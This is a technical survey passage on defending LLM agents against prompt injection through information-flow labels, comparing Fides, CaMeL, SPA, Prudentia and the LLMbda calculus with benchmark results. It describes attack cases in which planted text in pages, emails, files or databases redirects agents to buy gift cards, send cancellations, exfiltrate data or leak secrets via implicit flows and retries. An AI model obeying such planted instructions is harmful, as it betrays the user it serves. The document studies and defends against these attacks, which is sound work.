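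Costa and colleagues tested an attack in which the attacker knows which tools the agent has. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against Fides, which could still open variables and act on their contents. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. *AgentDojo* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes its attacks as relatively simple. This casts more doubt on the 21 than on the zero, because the policy check depends on labels and not on how persuasive the text is.

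The zero depends on two favourable choices. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it, so no attack could arrive through a mislabelled field. They also discounted some successes that AgentDojo had recorded, including three against Fides with checks on. Some of the discounted successes were calls that the policy had blocked. Others were actions that the policy permitted, such as creating a calendar event with no participants. The rest changed only the text of an answer, for example by making the agent recommend a particular place. If the protected output is everything the agent does, the permitted actions and altered answers violate noninterference.

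For performance without attacks, the averages over the four settings are as follows.

| Tasks completed | Basic, no checks | Basic, checks | Fides, no checks | Fides, checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 41.9% | 60.6% | 50.0% |
| o1 | 84.0% | 44.4% | 77.6% | 60.8% |

The paper reports headline gains of 8% with GPT-4o and 16% with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. These are percentage-point gains over a basic planner under the same checks. The headline loss of 6.3% is also in points, and applies to o1 with the checks off. With GPT-4o, the loss was 23.7 points, partly because the model often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model. A user moving from an unprotected agent to Fides with its checks on would lose about 23 points with o1 and 34 with GPT-4o.

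Better models can reduce the part of this loss that comes from poor planning, but they cannot remove the part that comes from the tasks themselves. About 43% of the banking and Slack tasks are data dependent, compared with only 5% of the workspace tasks. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a follow-up from Microsoft, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object to comparing Fides with an agent that acts freely, because real products ask the user to approve consequential actions. They measured the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents using GPT-5 completed without any approval. A basic agent that asks before every consequential call completed 35.1%. With label checks added, it asked only about violations and completed 43.4%, while Fides completed 57.1%.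 Their own agent, Prudentia, completed 72.7% by telling the model about the labels and policies so that it could plan around them.

Prudentia did even better on WASP, a benchmark with no data-dependent tasks in which agents comment on or upvote posts. It needed no approvals, and no attack succeeded. With OpenAI's o4-mini, it completed 63.9% of the tasks on a simulated Reddit site, compared with 36.1% for an unprotected agent, which the injected text often confused. Keeping untrusted text away from the planner improved both security and performance on these tasks.

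### Labels that last until tomorrow

Many agents keep information between requests, so an attack introduced in one request can take effect in a later one. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to save the details of an invoice on Monday and to pay it on Tuesday. If the invoice contains an attacker's account number, the agent must still have a record on Tuesday that the number came from an untrusted source.

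SPA stores each result as a value, its label, and a description for later planning. The planner writes the description from trusted information before any tool runs, so on Tuesday it can find the invoice without reading it. When the plan retrieves the value, it also retrieves the label from Monday.

For each request, SPA's planner writes one complete plan before any tool runs and cannot revise it. A checker then examines the plan, including both branches of every condition. If a condition depends on untrusted data, every step in both branches becomes untrusted. Compilers use the same remedy for implicit flows, and SPA can apply it because the whole plan exists in advance.

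SPA's label checks cut task completion by almost half. Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, on AgentDojo and on a version that splits each task into several requests. With the checks, completion fell from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original tasks and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the split ones. Attack success was only 0.4% and 0.3% without the checks, and fell to 0.0% and 0.2% with them, so fixing the plan in advance had already stopped almost all of the attacks. But these attacks mostly plant instructions, and the label checks are most useful against a false account number, which can do harm without an instruction. Girrens and Wang also acknowledge that their tests barely cover delayed attacks.

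### What the labels protect

Fides gives the stored goal no special protection. The user's request remains in the conversation, as it did in the unprotected inbox agent.

Fides mainly protects part of the action sequence, namely which consequential tools the agent calls and in what order. Even this protection is incomplete. In the AgentDojo tests, the policies for sending messages and creating calendar events allowed calls from an untrusted conversation if the recipients were entitled to the information and the message contained no untrusted link. Most of the policies also ignored the trust labels of the tool calls' arguments.

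The decision rule is safe while the planner keeps the untrusted text hidden, but only because the planner then has no beliefs about that text. Bel is empty, so the decision-rule condition becomes the action condition. Once the planner opens a variable, its model reads the attacker's words as any other agent would and may adopt the attacker's aim. Fides then limits the actions the agent can take toward that aim. The quarantined model reads untrusted text all the time, and nothing in Fides ensures that it keeps pursuing the user's aim.

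In the kettle example, the planner could ask the quarantined model for the cheapest kettle and pass the answer to the shop's purchase tool without reading it. The instruction on page 3 could make the quarantined model answer "gift card". If the policy checks only the call, the agent would then buy a gift card, even though its planner never saw the instruction. A policy that also checks the argument, as SPA's does, would block both the gift card and the legitimate purchase on page 1.

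## The LLMbda calculus: a proof for agents that write and run code

The planner in Fides chooses one tool call at a time, whereas in CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) a language model writes the whole task as a short program before the agent reads any untrusted data. CaMeL was introduced without a proof that its labels track every information flow. In *The LLMbda Calculus: AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found flows that CaMeL misses and proved a noninterference theorem for a small programming language that can express agents like CaMeL.

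### A plan written before the data arrives

Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model sees only this request and the descriptions of the tools. In an example from Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, it writes a plan in a restricted form of Python, roughly as follows:

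```
email   = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)
send_email(to=address, subject="Meeting tomorrow", body="See you there")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the three lines, and the quarantined model supplies the address.

The CaMeL paper pointed out that in Willison's original two-model design, hidden instructions in the email can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, so the agent makes the right tool call with the wrong argument. CaMeL therefore labels every value with capabilities, which record where the value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, a policy (a short Python function) checks the arguments and their capabilities and allows or denies the call. In the example, the policy lets the reminder go to an address the user already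 trusts, and the agent asks the user about any other. Willison worries that users will have to write and maintain such policies, and that too many approval requests will lead people to approve everything.

For the kettle request, the plan might have the quarantined model list the kettles and their prices, then use code to pick the cheapest and buy it if it costs less than $40. No page can change that code, because it is written before the agent opens any page. If the plan counts as the agent's decision rule, the decision-rule condition holds by construction. As in Fides, the instruction on page 3 can still corrupt the quarantined model's answer, for example by making it list a gift card as a very cheap kettle. The agent would then buy the gift card because of a false belief, as on page 4.

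### What a fixed plan leaves to the attacker

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes CaMeL's guarantee as control-flow integrity. The agent's tool calls must stay within a program determined by the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data may still control which of the program's branches runs. Noninterference forbids this if the branches differ in a protected output, as they did for z in the salary program.

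How much freedom this gives an attacker depends on the program. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL, with its policies switched off, on a banking task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs, the privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, and the loop carried out whatever instructions the file contained. The runs satisfied control-flow integrity because the plan never changed. The decision rule never changed either, but the rule was to follow the file's instructions, so whoever wrote the file could choose the agent's goal.

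Control-flow integrity can fail for a group of agents even when each member has it. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents: one to delegate work, one to query a database and one to send notifications. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address. The delegating agent's planner never saw this instruction, but its program pasted the summary containing it into a request to the notification agent. That agent treated the entire request as trusted, so a stranger's text became part of its stored goal and its plan included the extra email.

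Their remedy sends instructions and data between agents through separate arguments, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested it with five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the remedy.

### Fenton's example

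CaMeL's policies are only as good as its labels, and its interpreter gets some labels wrong. For example, Garby and colleagues found that inserting an untrusted value into a piece of text can produce text that counts as trusted. Another error involves branches, and they illustrate it with a program based on one that J. S. Fenton published in 1974. Let an account balance be secret, and suppose an attacker wants to know whether it exceeds some threshold. The program is essentially this:

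```
rich = True
tmp  = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email("attacker", "rich!")
```

CaMeL would block a program that sent the email inside a branch that depends on the balance. Here the branch only changes a variable. CaMeL raises the variable's label to "secret" when it runs the assignment, but leaves the label unchanged when it skips the assignment.

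| | Balance above threshold | Balance not above threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After line 3 | tmp is False, labelled secret | tmp is True, labelled public |
| After line 4 | rich is True, labelled public | rich is False, labelled public |
| Line 5 | sends the email | does nothing |

When the balance is high, the program skips the assignment in line 4, so nothing raises the label of `rich`. When the balance is low, `tmp` is still public, so line 4 is an ordinary public assignment. In both runs, `rich` reveals the secret but is labeled public. Integrity labels have the same problem. If the balance were a number on a stranger's web page, that number would determine the value of a variable labeled trusted.

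Dongol also concludes that tags that follow data but not branches are insufficient for some plans. A compiler avoids the problem by examining both branches, but a monitor can check only the run in progress. Monitors usually handle this by stopping the program when an assignment inside a secret branch would raise a variable's label, which *Generalizing Permissive-Upgrade in Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (2015) calls the no-sensitive-upgrade check. In the example, the run with the high balance stops at line 3, and the other run finishes without sending anything.

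This check stops some harmless programs, including ones that never use the variable again. A looser version allows the assignment, marks the variable as partially leaked, and stops the program only if it later tries to use the variable. Alternatively, as Staicu and colleagues describe, a programmer can add a statement before the branch that raises the variable's label in every run.

Even with the check, anyone who notices that the program stopped learns that the balance is high. Most information-flow systems tolerate a leak of one bit per run. But CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that retries after a failure and carries no labels from one attempt to the next. If each attempt chose its threshold according to whether the last one failed, 20 attempts would identify a balance among about a million possibilities. Peters-Gill and colleagues accept that their multi-agent version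 inherits the missed branches, although it does not retry.

The CaMeL paper calls formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. Nikolaou and colleagues add a step that checks each plan against rules such as "no payment ever has an untrusted recipient or amount" before it runs. CaMeL's interpreter does the remaining checks. Garby and colleagues instead prove a theorem about every program in their language.

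### Labels on values and on the conversation

LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language based on defining and applying functions. Every value carries a label, which in the simplest version is a subset of {U, S}, where U means untrusted and S means secret. A web page has the label {U}, a salary has {S}, and anything computed from both has {U, S}. To catch implicit flows, the interpreter also keeps a label for its current position in the program.

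The conversation with the language model is the only thing in the basic calculus that a program can change. It has its own label, which combines the labels of all the messages sent so far. Four commands act on it:

- Send adds a message and raises the conversation's label to cover it.
- Receive gets the model's reply, which the interpreter parses as code and runs.
- Fork runs part of the program on a copy of the conversation, then restores the original.
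- Clear empties the conversation and resets its label to that of the program's current position.

The model's reply runs at the label of the conversation that produced it. If the model has read an untrusted email, everything computed by the code it writes next is also untrusted. The theorem therefore holds regardless of what the model writes or how the interpreter parses it.

Fork and clear together reproduce the two-model pattern:

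```
quarantine(p) = fork (clear; ask p)
```

Suppose `p` contains an untrusted email. `fork` sets the main conversation aside, and `clear` starts an empty one, which becomes untrusted when the email enters it. The answer comes back with the label {U}, and the main conversation resumes with its old label. CaMeL and Fides build this separation into their architecture. In LLMbda it is a library function, and the theorem holds whether or not programmers use it.

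The rule from Fenton's example applies to the conversation. In one program from the paper, the agent tells the model to remember that x is false. If a secret is true, the agent then tells the model to set x to true. Finally, it asks for the value of x. When the secret is true, the interpreter stops before the second message, because a branch that depends on the secret is about to write to a public conversation. Relabelling the conversation as secret at that point would not be enough, because when the secret is false, the agent skips the second message, the conversation stays public, and the answer reveals the secret.

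Tools can require particular labels on their inputs. In another example from the paper, a user wants to send Bob a meeting reminder, but Bob's email contains a planted postscript asking for a cancellation notice instead. An agent that reads the email in its main conversation sends the cancellation. A second agent writes its plan first, reads the email in quarantine, and uses a mail tool that accepts only trusted subjects and bodies. It sends the reminder. But the tool accepts an untrusted recipient, because the address has to come from the email. The theorem therefore covers the reminder's text but not its recipient, and a different postscript could redirect the reminder.

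### When outputs are random

For an agent whose model answers with some randomness, let D(w) be the distribution of outcomes visible to an observer of trusted data when the untrusted input is w. Its probabilities may add up to less than 1. The shortfall is the probability that the program never finishes, which includes runs that the interpreter stops for breaking a rule. Probabilistic noninterference requires, for every pair of untrusted inputs w and w′ with the trusted inputs held fixed,

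D(w) = D(w′).

This also requires the program to finish equally often on both inputs. An interpreter that stops runs to prevent leaks cannot promise that, as Fenton's example showed. Garby and colleagues therefore prove a termination-insensitive version, which requires only that the two distributions be compatible. Distributions μ and ν are compatible if there is a third distribution ω such that, for every outcome x,

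μ(x) ≤ ω(x) and ν(x) ≤ ω(x), with Σ ω(x) ≤ 1.

In other words, some way of completing the unfinished runs would make the two distributions equal. The smallest candidate for ω assigns each outcome the larger of its two probabilities, so it is enough to check whether these larger values add up to at most 1. Suppose an agent makes a payment after reading one of two pages.

| Page w | Page w′ | Smallest ω | Total | Compatible? |
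| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pay A: 0.6 | pay A: 0.7 | pay A: 0.7 | 0.7 | yes |
| pay A: 0.9 | pay B: 0.9 | pay A: 0.9, pay B: 0.9 | 1.8 | no |
| pay A: 0.5 | pay B: 0.5 | pay A: 0.5, pay B: 0.5 | 1.0 | yes |

In the first row, the page changes only how often the agent finishes. In the second, the unfinished runs have a probability of 0.1, far too little to account for the change of payee. The third row shows how weak the condition becomes when programs often fail to finish. Every completed payment goes to A on one page and to B on the other, but half the runs on each page don't finish, and those runs could have made the two distributions equal.

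A bound from the paper makes this precise. Let Δ(μ, ν) be half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, and let div(μ) be the probability that a run under μ never finishes. If μ and ν are compatible, then

Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2.

The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the difference between them, so the total of the smallest ω is the average total of μ and ν plus Δ. Requiring this to be at most 1 gives the bound, and the argument also works in reverse. In the first row, Δ is 0.05 and the bound is 0.35. In the third row, both are 0.5. If an agent fails to finish in 1% of runs on each page, the page can shift its visible behaviour by at most 0.01 on this measure. If the agent always finishes, compatibility means exact equality. With a deterministic model, the condition is the usual one, that any two runs which both finish have the same visible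 outcome.

Garby and colleagues first tried comparing only the runs that finish, but rejected this definition. Suppose a program flips a fair coin and pays A on heads and B on tails, but the page can make it hang on tails. The page affects only whether the program finishes, yet it can raise A's share of the completed payments from half to all. The rejected definition would count this as a violation. The program satisfies the compatibility definition, because an ω with 0.5 for each payee covers the outcomes both with and without the hang.

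### Proving it for every program

The theorem shows that this property holds for every program in the calculus that does not use endorsement, including agents that generate code and run it. The proof compares each real run with an imaginary run that skips the untrusted work. As soon as a step's label becomes untrusted, the imaginary run replaces the rest of that step with an empty value and continues.

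Suppose a plan asks the quarantined model to summarise a page and then pays A whatever the summary contains. If the summary step fails to finish with probability 0.4 on one page and 0.3 on another, the agent pays A with probability 0.6 and 0.7. The imaginary run skips the summary and always pays A. In general, the argument has three parts:

1. The imaginary run gives every visible outcome at least as much probability as the real run does, because skipped work cannot hang or break a rule.
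2. The imaginary run has the same distribution for both pages, because it skips everything that depends on them.
3. The probabilities of the imaginary run add up to at most 1.

The imaginary run therefore supplies the ω that compatibility requires. Geoffrey Smith and Rafael Alpízar used a similar argument in 2011 for a simpler language, where they could cut the protected parts out of the program's text before running it. An agent's code may not exist until the model writes it, so Garby and colleagues had to define the skipping through 76 rules for running programs. They checked the proof in Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs.

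The interpreter is also a Lean program, and a further theorem relates it to the mathematical definition. If the interpreter takes its replies from a table that contains a randomly chosen reply for every possible conversation at every turn, each outcome occurs with exactly the probability that the definition gives it. Applying this result to a real model assumes that the model's replies depend only on the current conversation. A model that retained information from earlier conversations would violate this assumption, because clearing the conversation would not erase that information. The proof does not cover the code that contacts the model over the network.

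### The banking tests

To test the calculus, Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori, which plans first and reads untrusted data in quarantine. When a plan fails, CaMeL retries in a loop that has no labels. In LLMbda, an error that depended on untrusted data would make the next plan untrusted too. Randori therefore practises on invented data, with payment tools that do nothing, and writes its final plan before it touches the real account. The plan may endorse selected values, relabelling them as trusted.

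They used the banking part of AgentDojo, which has 16 user tasks and 9 injected attacks, and ran everything 3 times. Without attacks, each agent completed the following share of its 48 runs.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Randori | 75.0% | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| Randori without endorsement | not reported | 62.5% | 54.2% |
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | not reported | 70.8% |
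| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | not reported | 37.5% |

These figures are imprecise because there were so few tasks. For GPT-5.2, the 95% confidence intervals are 75% ± 18.9 points for Randori, 66.7% ± 23.4 for CaMeL without policies and 37.5% ± 26.6 for CaMeL with them, so all three overlap. The difference between Randori and CaMeL with policies is clearer in the runs with attacks, where Randori completed 65% of tasks (± 6.7) and CaMeL completed 30% (± 8.1), though only 233 of CaMeL's 432 attacked runs finished.

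Randori also enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies, and some of those are looser. For example, its tool for scheduling a payment requires a trusted amount but not a trusted recipient. Some of Randori's advantage in the comparison may come from these more permissive policies.

Randori resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs, which tested 144 combinations of task and attack 3 times on each of 3 models. Both failures involved GPT-5.2 and the same combination, in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill according to a file and the attacker replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Without endorsement the attack fails, but so does any legitimate task that needs information from a file to make a payment.

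The theorem explains only part of this resistance, and these tests are better evidence for planning first than for label tracking. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack requires a tool call or file read that the plan for the user's task would never contain, so planning first defeats it without any label checks. CaMeL with its policies off was almost as resistant, with 5 successful attacks in 622 completed runs.

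### What the theorem leaves open

Garby and colleagues model tools as functions inside the program and assume that someone has labelled every data source correctly and put the right checks in the tools. If a tool accepts an untrusted recipient, the theorem does not stop an attacker from choosing one.

Within those limits, the guarantee holds for any language model, even one that an attacker controls. If a plan contains no endorsements, it can do only what the tools' checks allow. This helps security because nobody has to establish that the model is well behaved. But because the theorem holds for any model, it does not constrain the model's goals. If the privileged model always plans to buy a gift card, like the faulty shopping agent that ignores the page, its plan is still labeled "trusted", and the purchase passes every check on trust labels.

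Like Fides, the theorem does not protect the quarantined model's aims. All of that model's answers are labeled "untrusted", and the theorem does not limit how untrusted values vary. If an email persuades the model to work for the attacker, noninterference still holds as long as no trusted output depends on the model's answers.

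## An email sorter: allowing untrusted data to count

An agent reads a stranger's email, sorts it into a category and sends an acknowledgement with the category as the subject. Strict noninterference would require the same subject for every email, so it rules this task out. Garby and colleagues use this agent to introduce endorsement in LLMbda. The program is essentially the following, with a made-up list of categories:

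```
answer = quarantine("Is this billing, support or general?", email)
tag    = endorse(trusted, answer)
send_email(to="bob@example.com", subject=tag, body="Acknowledged.")
```

The mail tool accepts only trusted subjects and bodies. The quarantined model's answer is untrusted because it comes from the email. The second line relabels the answer as trusted so the tool will accept it, and the reply goes out with a subject such as "general".

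### Endorsing one word

Endorsement changes only the trust part of a label. The result depends on the label of the value and the label of the program's current position, where U again means untrusted and S means secret:

| Label of the value | Label of the program's position | Label after endorsement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {U} | {} | {} |
| {U, S} | {} | {S} |
| {U} | {U} | {U} |

In the second row, the secret stays secret. The third row covers code that runs only because of untrusted data, such as a branch that a stranger's email selected. Endorsement has no effect there, because the interpreter adds the position's label back to the result.

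Nothing in the three-line program limits the answer to the three categories. An email could persuade the quarantined model to answer "Account closed, call this number", and the agent would send that as a trusted subject. Garby and colleagues therefore describe a bounded version of endorsement, which checks the answer against a fixed list:

```
copy = endorse(trusted, answer)
if copy in ["billing", "support", "general"] then copy else answer
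```

An answer not on the list keeps its old label, and the mail tool rejects it. The program has to endorse the answer before checking it. If it checked first, the branch would depend on untrusted data and the endorsement inside it would have no effect, as in the third row of the table. With three categories, the sender should have at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of influence over the subject, though Garby and colleagues have not yet proved such a bound.

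Fides policies can exempt untrusted answers that have very few possible values, based on the same reasoning. Costa and colleagues did not enable this exemption in their tests. Garby and colleagues object that a reviewer looking at one run can't tell whether an exempted value was the intended exception or a real leak, whereas an endorsement is visible in the program. Under either scheme, an answer chosen from a short list can still have large consequences. For example, a single yes-or-no answer could determine whether a plan makes a payment.

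### What the theorem still protects

The first LLMbda theorem excludes programs that use endorsement. For these programs, Garby and colleagues prove a second theorem, which they call insulated. They split each label into a trust part and a secrecy part, and consider an observer who sees all public data, trusted or not. If two runs differ only in their secrets, the outcomes this observer sees must have compatible distributions. The theorem holds whatever untrusted text the attacker supplies and whatever the program endorses.

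Suppose the quarantined model reads the email together with the user's salary, and the email contains an instruction to answer with the salary. The answer has the label {U, S}. Endorsement reduces this to {S}, so a tool that requires public data still rejects it. If endorsement cleared the whole label, an attacker could use it to publish the salary.

The designer chooses how to split the labels. If the trust part is empty, endorsement does nothing and the theorem reduces to the original one. If the trust part contains everything, endorsement can remove any label and the theorem guarantees nothing. Swapping the two parts gives a matching theorem for declassification, under which releasing secrets cannot make untrusted data trusted.

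The insulated theorem protects the confidentiality half of the label, but goal stability depends on the integrity half. Suppose the shopping agent endorses all of page 3, adopts the instruction there as its new request, and buys the gift card. The agent still satisfies the theorem as long as no secret leaks. A guarantee about its goal would require limits on what the program may endorse.

### A named intermediary

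One way to limit exceptions is to route them all through one place. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) studies systems in which information may pass between two parts only through a named intermediary. Its main example is a device that encrypts network messages. Messages arrive unencrypted on its "red" side and leave on its "black" side. The body of each message goes through an encryption unit, and the header, which network switches have to read, goes through a bypass. Red may influence both of these components and both may influence black, but red must not influence black directly. The property is called intransitive noninterference because permitting the two steps does not permit a direct flow.

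The 1982 definition cannot express this policy. If red must not interfere with black, the definition deletes every red command before comparing the output black receives, so even properly encrypted messages count as violations. Rushby adopts Haigh and Young's solution, which deletes a red command only if no action by the encryption unit or the bypass comes between that command and the output black receives.

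For the email agent, let the sorter be the only permitted route from an email to the planner.

| Order of events | What the definition requires |
| --- | --- |
| email arrives, sorter runs, planner acts | nothing, because the planner may respond to the email |
| sorter runs, email arrives, planner acts | the planner acts as if the email had never arrived |

This ensures that the sorter runs before the email can affect the planner. It doesn't limit what the sorter passes on, so a sorter that passes on the entire email would satisfy it. Rushby treats what the encryption unit and the bypass must do as a separate problem, but for a goal, that problem is most of the difficulty.

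### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, classify policies for releasing secrets by four questions: what information the system releases, who releases it, where in the system, and when. Intransitive noninterference addresses only "where". The questions carry over to changes in an agent's plan:

| Question | Example for secrets | Counterpart for a plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
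| What? | the average salary, but no individual salary | an email's category may change the plan, but its wording may not |
| Who? | who chooses which digits of a card number appear in a log | only the user may authorise a new payee |
| Where? | only through the encryption unit or the bypass | only at the step that sorts the email |
| When? | only after the buyer has paid | only after the user has confirmed the sender |

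A policy that leaves one of these questions open may fail. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a shop that may log up to four digits of a card number for each purchase. The policy limits what the shop may log but not who chooses the digits, so an attacker can ask for different digits each time and collect the whole number. An agent that lets each email correct one detail of a payment has a similar weakness, because a stranger could set the payee, the amount and the date with three emails.

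The "what" question has a precise form called delimited release, which Sabelfeld and Myers introduced. The programmer lists the expressions that the program may reveal. The program is secure if any two starting states that differ only in secrets, and give every listed expression the same value, lead to the same public results. For the email sorter, let cat(w) be the category that the quarantined model assigns to email w. The integrity counterpart is

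if cat(w) = cat(w′), then Act(r, w) = Act(r, w′)

where Act covers only the trusted parts of the agent's actions. This is the test for the decision-rule condition from the kettle example, with the category in place of the prices. The endorsement specifies which of the agent's beliefs a stranger may change. An email that says "file this under billing" may produce a false category, but it cannot give the agent a new rule for handling billing emails.

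How much protection this gives depends on what the program endorses. Sabelfeld and Sands note that permitting the release of an expression is equivalent to permitting the release of any reversible transformation of it. By the same reasoning, endorsing a faithful French translation of an email is as permissive as endorsing the email itself. In both cases the test can no longer fail, as with the kettle agent when Bel was the entire page.

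The rules for releasing secrets in *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a system for running agents, settle all four questions. When an agent wants to send sensitive data to a recipient who isn't already cleared for it, a person must approve the transfer. Each approval works once and covers only one agent process, one recipient, one exact message and the specific versions of the data in it. The data keeps its secrecy label afterwards. Each operation also has a minimum trust requirement, which approval to release a secret does not waive.

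Approval this narrow would also suit changes to a plan. For example, a user could approve a new payee for one payment, based on one version of one invoice. The system Zhang describes controls what the agent can do and where data can go after untrusted text has changed the model's plan. Zhang does not claim that it prevents such changes.

### Attackers who exploit the exceptions

An attacker may be able to use a permitted exception for a purpose its designer never intended. Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers addressed this for secrets in 2001 with robust declassification, which requires that an attacker who interferes with a program learn no more than one who only watches. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, give a one-line violation:

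```
p := u * s
```

Here p is public, s is secret, and u is untrusted and starts at zero. Someone who only watches sees p = 0 and learns nothing about s, but an attacker who sets u to 1 can read s directly.

Transparent endorsement, the counterpart for trust, allows a program to endorse a value only if whoever supplied the value could already read it. Kanniwadi and Myers illustrate it with a sealed-bid auction, where the program must endorse Alice's and Bob's bids before comparing them. Bob cannot read Alice's bid, but in the insecure version he can set his own to hers plus one. They call this mauling, which means changing data in a way that depends on other data, including data one cannot read.

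Too much secrecy causes the flaw in this auction. The labels prevent both bidders from reading either bid, so the rules allow copying Alice's bid into Bob's, which is equally secret. If each bidder can read their own bid, the rules block the copy because it would show Alice's bid to Bob.

An agent that chooses the cheapest of several suppliers' quotes could have the same flaw. One supplier might write, "Our price is one dollar below the lowest other quote in this inbox." A quarantined model that reads all the emails together can fill in the number. If the agent then endorses that number, the supplier wins by undercutting quotes it never saw. Reading each quote in a separate quarantine would prevent this.

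Nonmalleable information flow, which Ethan Cecchetti, Andrew Myers and Owen Arden introduced in 2017, combines the two ideas for programs that both endorse and declassify. The corrected auction, for example, endorses bids that their owners can read and then reveals the winner.

The original definition of nonmalleable flow counted the endorsements and declassifications that occurred during a run. If the insecure auction is changed to always return 0, no bidder can gain anything by mauling, but the definition still rejects it because the bad endorsement still occurs. This violates Sabelfeld and Sands's principle that a security definition should treat programs with the same behaviour alike.

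Kanniwadi and Myers replace these definitions with a comparison of attackers, using an approach from cryptography called the real-ideal paradigm. The real attacker can read all public data and change all untrusted data while the program runs, and the ideal attacker lacks some of these powers. A program p is secure if, for every real attacker A, there is an ideal attacker A′ such that

⟦p | A⟧ ≈ ⟦p | A′⟧

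where ≈ means that both produce the same trusted outputs and leak the same information on every input. In other words, the real attacker's extra powers make no difference. Each property corresponds to a different ideal attacker:

| Property | Can the ideal attacker change untrusted data? | Can it read public data? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noninterference | no | no |
| Robust declassification | no | yes |
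| Transparent endorsement | yes, but without mauling | no |
| Nonmalleable information flow | yes, but without mauling | yes |

The email sorter fails the first two properties, because an attacker who can't change the email can't change the subject of the reply. It should satisfy nonmalleable flow if the quarantined model reads only the sender's own email, since the sender could produce any permitted subject without using anyone else's data. But an agent that endorses page 3 and buys a gift card should also satisfy it, because the shop wrote the instruction and can read it. Nonmalleable flow prevents attackers from exploiting data they can't read, but it doesn't prevent them from openly asking for something else.

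### Endorsements that a model writes

In an ordinary program, a programmer decides where the endorsements go. In Randori, the model writes them into each plan before it sees any untrusted data, so an attacker cannot tell the model what to endorse. If a program later builds code from untrusted text, that code runs at an untrusted position, and its endorsements have no effect.

This protection fails if the program endorses the text before turning it into code. Suppose an agent endorses a note from an email and then asks the model to write a plan based on it. The plan runs as trusted code and can endorse anything else the attacker supplied, such as an account number. Garby and colleagues prevent such chains with robust endorsement, which adds a third mark, E, to every value it endorses and stops the program if it tries to endorse a value that already has the mark. Anything the plan computes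 also gets the mark, because the plan came from an endorsed note. Generated code can use only this restricted form of endorsement.

They do not have a general definition of what robust endorsement guarantees. One difficulty is that two programs can always produce the same results while only one lets an attacker control whether an endorsement happens. In these examples, u and v are both untrusted:

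```
if endorse(u) then endorse(v) else nothing
endorse(if u then v else nothing)
```

Both programs give the same value with the same label. In the first, the attacker's choice of u decides whether the program endorses v, while the second performs its single endorsement in every run. Noninterference compares outputs, so it cannot distinguish the two programs.

### "Follow this recipe"

Sometimes a user wants the agent to obey untrusted text. If a user says "follow this recipe" about a stranger's web page, the agent should follow the page's instruction to bake at 350°F, but not an instruction to email the user's files to the stranger. Qu and colleagues define instruction integrity as requiring every action to be traceable to an instruction from an authenticated user. If the user delegates to outside content, actions based on that content count as authorised "within the delegated scope". Siu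 and colleagues similarly count an outside instruction as an attack only if the resulting action does not serve the user's objective.

Delegation changes the noninterference condition. If the whole recipe is simply untrusted, the agent may not let it determine the steps. If the whole recipe is trusted, its author can direct the agent to do anything. A middle course is to define scope(w) as the part of page w that the user has agreed to follow, and require that

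if scope(w) = scope(w′), then Rule(r, w) = Rule(r, w′).

For the recipe, the scope might include ingredients, quantities, oven temperatures and times. Two pages that agree on these must leave the agent with the same decision rule, even if one also contains a request for the user's files. In Zhang's system, delegation can't increase authority, so an agent that hands the cooking to a helper can't give it powers the agent lacks. A recipe given only part of the agent's authority could therefore change the shopping list without gaining access to the user's email.

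Some scopes are much harder to write down than a recipe's. Randori's banking tasks include paying a bill according to a file, and the plan has to endorse the account number and the amount. Bounded endorsement would reject both, because nobody can list all valid account numbers in advance. Robust endorsement would accept them, but it places no limit on which account number the file contains. Garby and colleagues conclude that the justification has to come from the user, who chose to rely on the file, and that the endorsement only "records that delegated trust".

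Both successful attacks on Randori exploited this delegation by replacing the file's contents. An attack of the same kind succeeded in CaMeL's own tests, but CaMeL's developers placed it outside their threat model. In such a task, the user trusts a particular biller but names only a file in the request, so anyone who can edit the file inherits that trust. If the user approved a specific version of the file, as in Zhang's scheme for secrets, a later replacement would need new approval. This would not help a user who had never seen the genuine bill.

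Another gap in the theory is that Kanniwadi and Myers assume trust relationships are fixed before the program starts. They leave changes during a run to future work. A user who says "follow this recipe" halfway through a conversation changes who may direct the agent, so their results do not cover this case.

### Does an endorsement policy restate the alignment problem?

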